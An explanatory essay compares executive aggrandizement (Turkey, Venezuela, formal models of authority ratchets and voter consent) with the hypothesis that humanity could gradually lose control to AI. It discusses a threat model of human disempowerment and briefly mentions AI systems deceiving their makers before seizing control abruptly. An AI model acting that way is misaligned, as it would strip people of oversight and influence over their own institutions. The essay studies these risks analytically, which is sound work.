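# Executive aggrandizement as a model for AI-driven gradual disempowerment, and its limits

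## What are executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment?

Executive aggrandizement is the process by which an elected leader weakens the checks on their own power, one at a time and by legal means. It is now among the more common ways in which democracies decline. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over their roles, even if nobody intends it. Both ideas describe a loss of control through small steps, few of which need to break any law. Political scientists have observed executive aggrandizement in many countries and know a good deal about how it proceeds. No society has yet been seen to lose control to AI in this way, so predictions about it have to rely on theory or the nearest precedent.

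### Backsliding by legal means

The term executive aggrandizement comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Bermeo defines democratic backsliding as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Generals can carry it out as well as presidents, and it can end in outright dictatorship or in a regime somewhere between democracy and autocracy. Because the concept is so broad, Bermeo divides it into six varieties. Executive aggrandizement is one of these, and it is easiest to understand next to two of the others.

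In a coup d'état, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the head of government. In a self-coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and concentrates power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. In executive aggrandizement, a leader keeps the constitution in force but dismantles the checks on executive power piece by piece over years, using new laws, referendums, constitutional assemblies, or courts and legislatures in which supporters have gained a majority.

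Pace and legality set aggrandizement apart. Bermeo treats legality as the defining feature, meaning that every institutional change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official. The leader can then present the change as what the voters asked for.

Self-coups have become rare. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. She attributes the change in methods partly to outside pressure. Aid sanctions now tend to follow the illegal removal of an elected government, and there is strong evidence that they have reduced the number of coups. They are much less effective against a leader who has won a referendum.

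### Turkey, 2010 to 2017

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party won Turkey's national elections in 2002 and increased its vote share in 2007 and 2011, which gave it the seats to legislate quickly. On 12 September 2010 the government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. According to IFES, which records elections worldwide, 57.88 per cent of voters said yes. Much of the package was liberal. It cut back the military courts, extended collective bargaining and ended the immunity of the officers behind the 1980 coup. It also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 permanent judges to 17, and Bermeo reports that the president could name 14 of them.

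That figure sounds more drastic than the change was. The Middle East research group MERIP pointed out in *Unpacking Turkey's Court-Packing Referendum* (2010), published a few weeks after the vote, that the president had already appointed every judge on the old court, choosing from nominees put forward by the senior judiciary and other state bodies. The new rules kept that method for most seats and gave three to parliament. The four existing alternate judges became permanent members, which left only two new seats to fill immediately. The European Union had supported the amendments, and MERIP judged the charge of court-packing largely baseless. By contrast, Merve Tahiroglu (2019), in written testimony to the US Helsinki Commission, listed 2010 as the first of four years (with 2014, 2016 and 2017) in which legal changes increased the executive's influence over judicial appointments. The 2010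 text does not settle the matter, because the same power can seem harmless under one president but not under another. Abdullah Gül was president in 2010, and Erdoğan took over in August 2014.

The events of 2014 were less ambiguous. In December 2013 prosecutors had opened corruption investigations that reached cabinet ministers and their families. The government called this an attempted judicial coup by followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric and former ally. It then turned to the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, the body, chaired by the justice minister, that promotes, transfers and disciplines Turkey's judges. *Peer Review Mission on the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (Giegerich, 2014), a review for the European Commission, reports that in January 2014 the minister proposed a change in the membership of the council's chambers, a majority agreed, and the next day the reshuffled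 First Chamber transferred the prosecutors it held responsible for the investigations. In February parliament passed Law 6524, which gave the minister control over the council's inspectors and dismissed all the council's staff. Within six months, Bermeo writes, more than three thousand sitting judges had been removed.

Her summary is broadly right but needs two corrections, the first about the law. On 10 April 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down most of the minister's new powers, and parliament corrected the statute in June. But the court's rulings do not apply retroactively, and by then 80 of the council's 137 inspectors had lost their posts. Adem Kartal, a vice-president of the inspection board, never got his back. In *Kartal v. Türkiye* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had denied him access to a court.

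The word "removed" also needs correcting, because most of the judges and prosecutors affected in 2014 were moved to other posts rather than dismissed. Human Rights Watch, in *Turkey's Human Rights Rollback* (2014), reported that judges and prosecutors were reassigned and demoted across the country. It added that the government could not get all the control it wanted by statute, but in practice could change who sat in the council's chambers and organise the mass reassignment. One decree of 11 June 2014 replaced more than 2,500 judges and prosecutors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Gov't replaces more than 2,500 judges and prosecutors in latest mass purge* (2014). The purges accelerated after the failed coup of July 2016, as Tahiroglu recounts, and Kartal lost his job as a prosecutor that August.

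In April 2017 the government held another referendum, on amendments that replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one and abolished the office of prime minister. A month earlier the Venice Commission (2017), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had called the proposal a "dangerous step backwards" for democracy and warned of a "personal regime" in *110th PLENARY*. The sequence took seven years, and Erdoğan never needed to suspend the constitution.

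### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Researchers who worry about humanity losing control to AI have mostly pictured something like a coup, in which AI systems deceive their makers for a time and then act abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route with no abrupt act. It argues in six steps about where present incentives lead. The argument isn't based on an experiment or formal model, and the title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), identifies it as a position paper.

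1. Large societal systems, such as governments and markets, broadly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does so. They claim only that today's systems are fairly well aligned, and they do not claim that these systems are just. Nothing guarantees that the alignment will last.

2. Two mechanisms maintain it. One is explicit control: people vote, choose what to buy, strike and boycott. The other is dependence on people. A customer can rely on finding coffee in the shop because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer earns wages to spend on it. In the United States consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States, likewise, need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters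 more than votes do, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both mechanisms weaken. Workers whom no firm needs cannot usefully strike, and they have less to spend. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments that live on oil revenue do now.

4. Societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively. Media companies have used testing and recommendation algorithms to make their products more addictive. An AI system could search for weaknesses in human psychology faster and more thoroughly.

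5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one spreads. The tobacco industry spent decades turning its money into influence over both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can backfire as well. Suppose that the state supports everyone whose wages AI has wiped out. Citizens then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for its taxes.

6. If these systems drift away from people together, people end up disempowered, by which the authors mean unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they could no longer secure what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe.

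The claims about the present (1, 2 and most of 5) are fairly easy to accept. The argument depends much more on claim 3, which assumes AI that can replace people across nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move into others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will be different because it can compete with human thinking in general, including in any new work people might move into. Someone who rejects this prediction about technology has little reason to worry about the rest.

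The argument also has to explain why people would not see the drift and stop it, since weaker dependence on them does not by itself abolish elections. Kulveit and colleagues answer mainly with competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning falls behind its rivals. Firms that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on politics and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. These pressures are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not offer a proof that they always win. They describe a "substantial risk" and attach no probability to it. The comparison with oil states is also limited, since even the richest of those governments still needs human officials and soldiers.

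### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may well grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but the economy booms and people live on capital income, redistribution or a basic income. More and more economic activity serves the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's cultural position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose art and networks are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. Elections continue, crime may fall and public services may improve, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

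In absolute disempowerment, which is much grimmer, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Culture becomes unintelligible or harmful to them. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out for lack of followers, but once AI systems can sustain an ideology, it no longer needs human followers to survive. The law becomes too complex to follow without an AI intermediary, and the state comes to treat human participation as a source of error or a security risk.

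Whether relative disempowerment is a harm is open to question, since everyone in the scenario might be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues concede, in the case of culture, that the outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they regard losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends as an enormous loss of human potential. In practice, comfortable people without leverage would also struggle to object if their comfort later began to decline.

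Gradual disempowerment does not require a plot by people or AI systems. The risk exists, the authors write, "without any coordinated power-seeking", because it can come from people and institutions following local incentives. For example, AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states compete over AI for strategic advantage, and some people who have romantic relationships with AI systems try to reduce the stigma. All of these actors pursue their own goals deliberately. The authors do not deny that some actors might also seek power, but argue that nobody has to want the overall result.

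### Five features of executive aggrandizement

Whether executive aggrandizement is a good model for gradual disempowerment depends on how many of its features carry over. Five matter most.

1. There is an agent with an aim. Somebody, the aggrandizer, wants fewer obstacles, and journalists, judges and voters can name that person or party. The aim need not be dictatorship. Bermeo thinks that such leaders often act defensively: all three of Rafael Correa's elected predecessors as president of Ecuador lost office early, and Correa set about rebuilding the institutions around him. She even allows that backsliding can sometimes occur with the intention of deepening democracy.

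2. The steps are small and lawful. Established democracies routinely amend their election, media and association laws, so a new statute of this kind does not look alarming on its face, and critics find it difficult to prove a bad purpose behind it.

3. The checks are the target. Aggrandizers go after formal checks, meaning the rules and bodies that openly constrain power, such as courts, legislatures, elections and a free press. When Turkey's government took hold of the council that governs judges' careers, the loss of judicial independence was no side effect of some other project.

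4. People can recognise at least some of the acts as violations of their rights or of the rules. This is the least secure of the five, since Bermeo herself says that slow slides often lack a "bright spark" to set off resistance. Still, each act has a date, a text and an author. In 2014, 130 members of parliament took Law 6524 to the Constitutional Court. Teoman Gökçe, a member of the High Council, announced his resignation from its First Chamber hours before the June decree came out, and predicted that Turks would remember it as "The Decree of Injustice".

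5. Opponents can win the office back. An aggrandizer's power comes with a post that is still up for election, even if the contest is no longer fair. As long as some electoral competition survives, Bermeo argues, power can be "clawed back". Late in 2015, after mass protests and defeats in local elections, Correa announced that he would not run again in 2017.

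## Why do small legal steps pass without being stopped?

Opponents of Turkey's government saw many of its steps coming. They challenged one law in the Constitutional Court and largely won, but the executive still ended up with far more power than it had in 2010. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why lawful, piecemeal change succeeds. Political scientists have proposed several other explanations, most of which apply to AI at least in part, and this is the strongest part of the comparison.

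### Each step makes the next one easier

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries where elected leaders weakened democracy, including Venezuela, Russia, Hungary and the United States. They argue that the gradual pace helps cause democratic decline, for one institutional reason and one psychological reason.

The institutional reason is that the parts of a liberal democracy depend on each other. Fair elections need independent courts and a free press, and courts stay independent more easily when governments can lose elections. A leader who weakens one part therefore meets less resistance when weakening the next. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, and the constitution of 1999 strengthened the president and replaced the two legislative chambers with one. It also let voters recall the president, so it did not look like a plan for autocracy. Opponents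 tried the recall in 2004 and lost. Shortly afterwards Chávez's majority enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new places with loyalists. This would have been harder in 1998, when the two old governing parties still held 27 of the 54 Senate seats. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left Chávez's coalition with every seat. A year later Venezuela fell below Haggard and Kaufman's threshold for an electoral democracy.

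The psychological reason concerns the opponents. People who would unite against a coup can disagree about whether an ambiguous new law is worth a fight, and about how far to go in fighting it. In 2002 a group of Venezuelan opposition leaders and officers briefly arrested Chávez. Their civilian leader, Pedro Carmona, announced that he would scrap the constitution and dissolve the legislature. Moderates could hardly defend that, and Chávez returned able to present himself as the defender of democracy. Ambiguity can also put off outsiders. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, kept Hungary in its "Free" category until 2019, nine years after Viktor Orbán won his parliamentary supermajority. (Haggard and Kaufman add that people measure each abuse against what they have grown used to, which is a separate claim about perception.)

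In thirteen of the sixteen countries, scores fell clearly on all four measures that Haggard and Kaufman compare: the independence of the high court, the freedom of civil society groups, media censorship and the autonomy of election authorities. This could be because weakening one institution weakens the others, or because leaders attacked all of them at once. Haggard and Kaufman call the "slippery slope" a hypothesis and say that a firmer claim would require closer study of the order in which leaders introduced their measures. In some countries, the decline stopped short of authoritarian rule. Eight of the eleven countries that began with weaker democratic institutions became authoritarian. None of the five liberal democracies did by the book's classification, although Hungary fell below the threshold for democracy in a later version of the data.

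The institutional argument has a fairly close AI counterpart. Once an office has digitised its files and let software sort the applications, letting software decide them takes much less work. But Chávez's early steps removed people who could have blocked the later ones, whereas automation mainly makes the later steps easier. The clerks who might have objected do leave, but as a side effect.

Opponents seem, if anything, more likely to be divided over AI. Software reaches one occupation or public service at a time, and the people it displaces in one are still customers in the others. A translator who has lost work to AI may be happy to have an automated tax return. This is reasoning by analogy, and the sixteen countries offer no direct evidence for it.

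### The authority ratchet

Chávez packed his court, but *Executive absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) uses a formal model to show that an executive's authority can keep growing even when the court is independent, wants to limit the executive and fully understands what the executive is doing.

Authority over some area of policy, say immigration, is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The executive always wants more. The court has an ideal level, κ, which it adjusts to circumstances, θ. In a war or a slump θ is high and the court would like the executive to have more authority than usual. If authority in a given round is y, the court's payoff is

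−(y − κ − θ)²

so it loses out whenever authority is either above or below what the moment calls for. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Both sides see the current θ. Neither knows what later ones will be.
2. The executive claims a level of authority.
3. The court upholds the claim or rejects it. If it upholds the claim, that level becomes a floor which no later ruling can lower. If it rejects the claim, authority returns to the existing floor and stays there for good.

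A permanent rejection sounds like a formidable weapon, but Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's 2020 working paper of the same title shows why the court never uses it. Some numbers help. Suppose that the court's ideal is 0.25 and the executive already has exactly that. Suppose also that each round matters half as much as the one before, that θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5, and that the executive always claims as much as the court will bear. Solving the model's equations for three calm rounds in a row (θ = 0) gives this sequence:

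- **Round 1.** The floor is 0.25, and the executive gets 0.49. The court could hold authority at 0.25, which would suit it perfectly in calm times. But the executive would then be stuck at 0.25 in the next emergency, when the court would want it to have far more.
- **Round 2.** The floor is now 0.49. Refusal can no longer bring back 0.25, only prevent a further rise. The executive gets 0.57.
- **Round 3.** The floor is 0.57, and the executive gets 0.62.

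Refusal achieves less each time because it can only protect what the court has not yet given away. Even so, Howell and colleagues prove that the largest step the court will tolerate always shrinks as authority accumulates. In the example, the steps fall from 0.24 to 0.08 to 0.05. An executive who already has a lot of authority can deal with most emergencies, so the court gives up less by refusing. But there is always some claim the court prefers to uphold, because a small enough claim does it almost no harm today, while the flexibility lost by refusing is always worth something. A severe enough emergency (θ of about 1.12 or more after the third round) makes the court grant everything at once. In the long run, the executive gets full authority with probability 1.

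Howell and colleagues also add elections to their model. An executive who expects to hand the office to a rival has a reason not to enlarge its power, but this stops the growth only if incumbents are likely enough to lose. In another variant, when the court rejects a claim, it rules out only claims that are at least as large. The court still lets the executive's power grow, but Howell and colleagues can no longer prove that the executive always ends up with all the power.

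The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that emergencies can be extreme and that authority, once granted, never lapses. In practice, courts sometimes reverse themselves, and a grant of power can come with an end date. The Roman Republic usually limited its dictators to six months, and the arrangement lasted for centuries before Sulla and Caesar abused it. The published article's abstract is accordingly a little more careful than the working paper's, describing an "often persistent accumulation" of authority.

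With AI, each step could change the starting point for the next decision through lost skill rather than legal precedent. Suppose a benefits agency gives its routine claims to software. Over the next few years its experienced caseworkers retire or move on, and it trains few new ones because there is little for them to practise on. A supplier then offers to automate the difficult claims too. The agency can refuse, but it would still have a half-automated office short of experienced people, rather than the old office in which people could handle every claim.

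The model only partly fits agencies' adoption of AI. The court in the model gives way because a refusal would be permanent, whereas an agency that turns down a system this year can buy a better one next year. Competition might supply some of the pressure to accept, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, but that is a different mechanism. Skills also differ from precedents because an agency can rebuild them, though slowly and at some expense, so the AI floor is hard to lower but not permanent.

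The model's finding that authority can grow without an ambitious claimant carries over well to AI. Howell and colleagues note that the executive would still reach full authority if the court itself chose the size of every step, though more slowly, because the court would pause whenever circumstances were unfavourable. An overseer who wants only to be ready for the next emergency could build up irreversible authority unaided, and many managers who buy AI systems fit that description.

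### When citizens accept the trade

The court in that model wants the executive to have less power, but voters often don't mind if it has more. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask how small steps can end in catastrophe when the people who stand to lose could have reacted in time, and their explanation does not require anyone to be fooled.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the model in a simple form. Voters want a policy at position 0. The incumbent's preferred policy lies between 0 and 1, so it is tolerable to voters but not ideal. In each round the incumbent faces a challenger, who wants what the voters want with probability γ. Otherwise the challenger is an extremist at −1, which is worse for voters than the incumbent. The incumbent can use each round to tilt the next election, which raises φ, the chance of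 staying in office after losing the voters' support. This chance starts at zero and never falls.

These voters value democracy only because it lets them replace the incumbent when somebody better comes along. If the challenger is an extremist and the incumbent is making elections less fair, keeping the incumbent gives them better policy now but leaves them less able to change their minds later. Removing the incumbent protects that ability at the expense of worse policy now.

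Luo and Przeworski find that democracy erodes in two ways. Under what they call "populism", the incumbent is close to what voters want, or good challengers are rare. Voters then gain little from being able to replace the incumbent, so they keep supporting them and knowingly let their advantage grow. Under "polarization", the incumbent is so unappealing that they can stay in office only by tilting elections. Voters expect this and oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, which leaves the incumbent no reason for restraint. Democracy survives between these extremes, but even there citizens have to allow an appealing incumbent some extra security in office.

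Useful AI fits the populism pathway, with an AI-run service as the incumbent and a human-run alternative as the challenger. If the software is quick, cheap and usually right, people might reasonably decline to pay for keeping a human-run alternative that they expect to use rarely. The polarization pathway, in which a ruler stays in power against the public's wishes, would better fit a government or company that forces a disliked system on people who have no way to leave.

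The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that make consent to AI look more dangerous. In Luo and Przeworski's model, γ does not change, so challengers are as good after ten rounds as after one. Human alternatives to AI probably deteriorate with disuse, so accepting AI today makes accepting it tomorrow more sensible. The model's incumbent also keeps the same preferences throughout, but people who adopt an AI service because it is good now have no such guarantee about later versions or owners.

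The larger problem is that people don't consent to AI in the way the model's voters consent. Those voters foresee the whole path and make one collective decision in each round, whereas people accept AI through many separate choices about things like a doctor's letter, a bank or a tutor for their children. Each choice may be well informed, but nobody is asked to approve their combined effect.

### Legality as a disguise

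Some voters let an abuse pass without weighing it up. They do not recognise it, because it looks like something any democracy might do. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) describes how leaders entrench themselves in power through ordinary legal mechanisms that democracies also have. They sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, prosecute opponents under existing criminal law, and justify election rules that favour themselves as protection against fraud. Like Bermeo, Varol thinks outside pressure helped these methods spread. By 1998 the United States was running programmes to promote democracy in more than 100 countries, and these concentrated on obvious abuses.

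The disguise works because honest reformers use the same tools. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris and colleagues (2021) in which a leader may be an ideologue, who wants only to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power. In one outcome, both types propose the most extensive reform voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which type of leader they have. Voters can protect themselves by tolerating only modest reforms, but then they lose policies they wanted. Scheppele is more hopeful in *Autocratic Legalism*. She observes that legalistic autocrats often borrow tactics from one another, so the public can learn to recognise these tactics early.

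Leaders also defend their measures publicly, often in the name of democracy, but this wins them little support. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) ran survey experiments with 3,008 Americans in the days before the November 2024 election and with 2,000 Poles between December 2024 and February 2025. The Americans read a mock news report about a state law that let an official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The Poles read about a plan to bring public media under government control. Bor and Mazepus randomly varied which party was responsible and whether it gave no justification, appealed to its electoral mandate or claimed that the other party threatened democracy. They then measured support on a scale from 0 to 1.

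| Change in support | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party is responsible | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Party appeals to its mandate | +0.004 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Party claims a threat from its rival | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.04 |

The American result is partly because many people barely absorbed the justification. Only 59 per cent could identify it afterwards. In Poland, Bor and Mazepus made respondents reread the text if they got the details wrong, and the justifications still affected only those whose own party was responsible, by 0.06 to 0.08.

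These results count against the idea that fine words win people over, but they are much less informative about legality, because every version of the story described a measure going through normal channels, with no illegal measure for comparison. Every version also included critics, whom real readers may never come across. Indifference may be enough for an aggrandizer, and average support was close to the midpoint, "neither support nor oppose", even though the American report quoted a non-partisan group warning that the governor could take control of election results.

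The adoption of AI may have no hidden purpose. A department that buys AI software to shorten its queues usually does want shorter queues, though a government could also use AI to escape constraint. Critics of an aggrandizer can look for the hidden purpose and point to the same law in Hungary or Venezuela. It is much harder to object to a single routine software contract, because critics have to argue that a sincere and perhaps successful improvement is one of many that could add up to a loss of control.

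### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A recent American programme shows how a lawful delegation can work in practice. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization, or approval before treatment. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) describes how the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in June 2025.

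Since 1 January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that private technology companies carry out the reviews and that CMS invited them to use AI and machine learning. The agency set the terms itself in a request for applications. So CMS delegated the reviews to companies, and the companies decide, with CMS's encouragement, how much of the work to give to software.

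The rules require a clinician to review every denial, and patients can appeal. But the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, which gives them an incentive to deny requests. A company forfeits its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this corrects the incentive only when patients appeal.

CMS also monitored the contractors. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, Hanson reports. The public learned of the letters only in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued for records. Writing for the EFF, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. The EFF is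 a party to the dispute and wants stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) make clear in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. But in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) also found doctors and patients describing the trial as "horrendous", while federal officials maintained that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

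On 16 July 2026, Senate Democrats tried to end the Medicare prior authorization pilot, but the Senate rejected the attempt along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Some of this fits the mechanisms well. WISeR extended an existing practice, since Medicare already required prior authorization for a short list of services such as implanted spinal stimulators. The party-line vote also recalls Bor and Mazepus's finding that people judge a measure largely by whose it is, although senators have other reasons to vote with their party. Consent explains much less, because many of the doctors and patients affected dislike the programme and have said so. Within seven months of the launch, its critics had identified the responsible agency and the contractors and had contested the programme in a vote, but it survived because they lacked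 the votes.

There is also no sign yet that the change would be hard to reverse. Medicare had no advance reviewers for most of the procedures on the new list, so the software did not replace anyone for those procedures. If Congress ended the pilot now, doctors in the six states could go back to the old rules, and CMS would not have to rehire anyone.

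## Which checks on power are lost in each case?

The WISeR pilot left America's formal checks unchanged, and its critics used several of them. Turkey's government, by contrast, targeted a formal check in 2014, the body that governs judges' careers, but it needed people as much as before. Turkish workers still paid for the state, and officials and conscripts still ran and defended it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that courts, votes and legislatures could survive while the state stops depending on people, the reverse of the Turkish case. The two kinds of check support each other. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because the constitution requires it, and partly because staying would mean relying on officials who might stop work, taxpayers who might stop paying and soldiers who might not obey. Without the second reason, whether it leaves depends only on its respect for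 the rules. Kulveit and colleagues look for this loss of dependence in tax revenue, the security forces and the law.

### Tax revenue

Most governments depend on taxes, so they do better when their citizens are productive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' need for labour, taxes and soldiers pushed them towards more responsive institutions. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection also relies mostly on voluntary payment, because forcing everyone to pay would be very expensive.

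A state living on AI profits would gain less from educating people and lose less when they refused to cooperate.

This requires the state to get hold of the profits, and American politicians have begun to discuss how. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift within a few years from a largely theoretical debate about "robot taxes" to concrete proposals. Senator Mark Kelly, for instance, wants technology firms to pay into an AI Horizon Fund that would support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI as one of their remedies, but the more revenue such a tax raises, the less the state relies on taxing people. They propose spending some of the money on subsidies for human participation in important sectors, which would keep people involved only for as long as the government chose to pay.

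### Soldiers and police who can refuse

The security forces restrain a government in two ways. If the government treats them badly, or does too much harm to the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders, although no constitution lists this among its checks and balances. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

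Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state able to predict unrest could suppress it early, which would take away mass protest as a last resort.

The check could weaken long before AI replaces the last soldier. Suppose an operation needs 500 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. If the operation needs only 20 people, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real refusals tend to spread from one soldier to another and a single refusal rarely stops an operation. But it suggests that the number of people who must go along with an order matters a good deal, even when some people remain involved.

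*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. AI agents lack the loyalty and sense of honour on which such regimes rely. Outsiders can hack or misuse them, and automation leaves the regime with more citizens who are redundant and disaffected.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a state can control its own AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. Even if control fails, though, a ruler's insecurity does not necessarily give citizens a check on his power. A conscript may refuse to fire on a crowd because his relatives could be in it, whereas a hacked drone obeys whoever hacked it. The disaffected citizens are a more serious threat to the regime, but they would have to confront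 it without being able to withhold work it needs.

### Making and applying the law

The law is a formal check on power, but it depends on people to draft statutes, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. A caseworker may accept a form that arrives a day late, and a police officer may give a warning instead of making an arrest. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion helps keep institutions tied to human interests.

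AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If they also drafted legislation and decided cases, much of the human discretion in that work would disappear, and statutes would no longer need to be simple enough for a person to follow. Oversight bodies could keep all their legal powers and still struggle to use them, because reviewing one AI system's decision might require another AI system. A court in that position would still be legally independent, but it would rely on software to understand the decisions it reviews.

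Replacing officials with software also makes the law harder to enforce. As *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out, civil and criminal law typically guide behaviour by threatening a sanction. An official who carries out an unlawful order risks prosecution, which gives them a personal reason to refuse. Software has no career or liberty to lose, so this threat doesn't deter it. Lawmakers could make the operator or the minister liable instead, but that would require legislation.

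I would not assume that the law must become harder to understand, however.

 

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, note that AI could also give citizens accurate information about their rights. Someone with a good AI adviser might understand more of the tax code than most people do today. This loss seems the least certain of the three.

### The evidence from oil states

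Some states no longer need much tax money from their people, although no state has yet stopped needing people altogether. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue. If dependence on taxpayers keeps governments responsive, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He examined whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the year. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s lost about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other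 farm exports did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs more people and puts less money directly into the treasury.

To find the reason for the oil effect, Ross then added possible explanations to the model one at a time and checked how much of the effect each one accounted for.

| Possible explanation | What Ross added | Change in the oil effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes reduce demands for a say | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | 17% smaller |
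| Spending buys off opposition | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Money pays for repression | Military spending as a share of GNP | 6% smaller |
| Money pays for repression | Military personnel as a share of the workforce | 7% larger |

Taxation explains at most a modest part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross allowed it two or three years to work instead of one, which is hard to reconcile with a slow loss of leverage over decades. The military results are mixed too. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but Ross found no link between oil and the number of people serving in them.

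More seriously, a footnote in the article reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross used fixed effects, a method that in essence compares each country with its own past. Countries with oil may therefore differ from the rest in some lasting way unrelated to oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested that possibility using data going back to 1800 and fixed-effects models. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

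In reply, Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that a rise in democracy across 53 resource-rich countries proves little, because countries without oil were becoming democratic faster. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and the difference remained when the analysis included fixed effects. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments across the developing world nationalising their oil industries or renegotiating contracts in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

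In a later, more sceptical review, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that any such curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, while Southeast Asia's split between democracies and lasting dictatorships. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, because the states that can be counted are not a fair sample of those that might have existed. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and they suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

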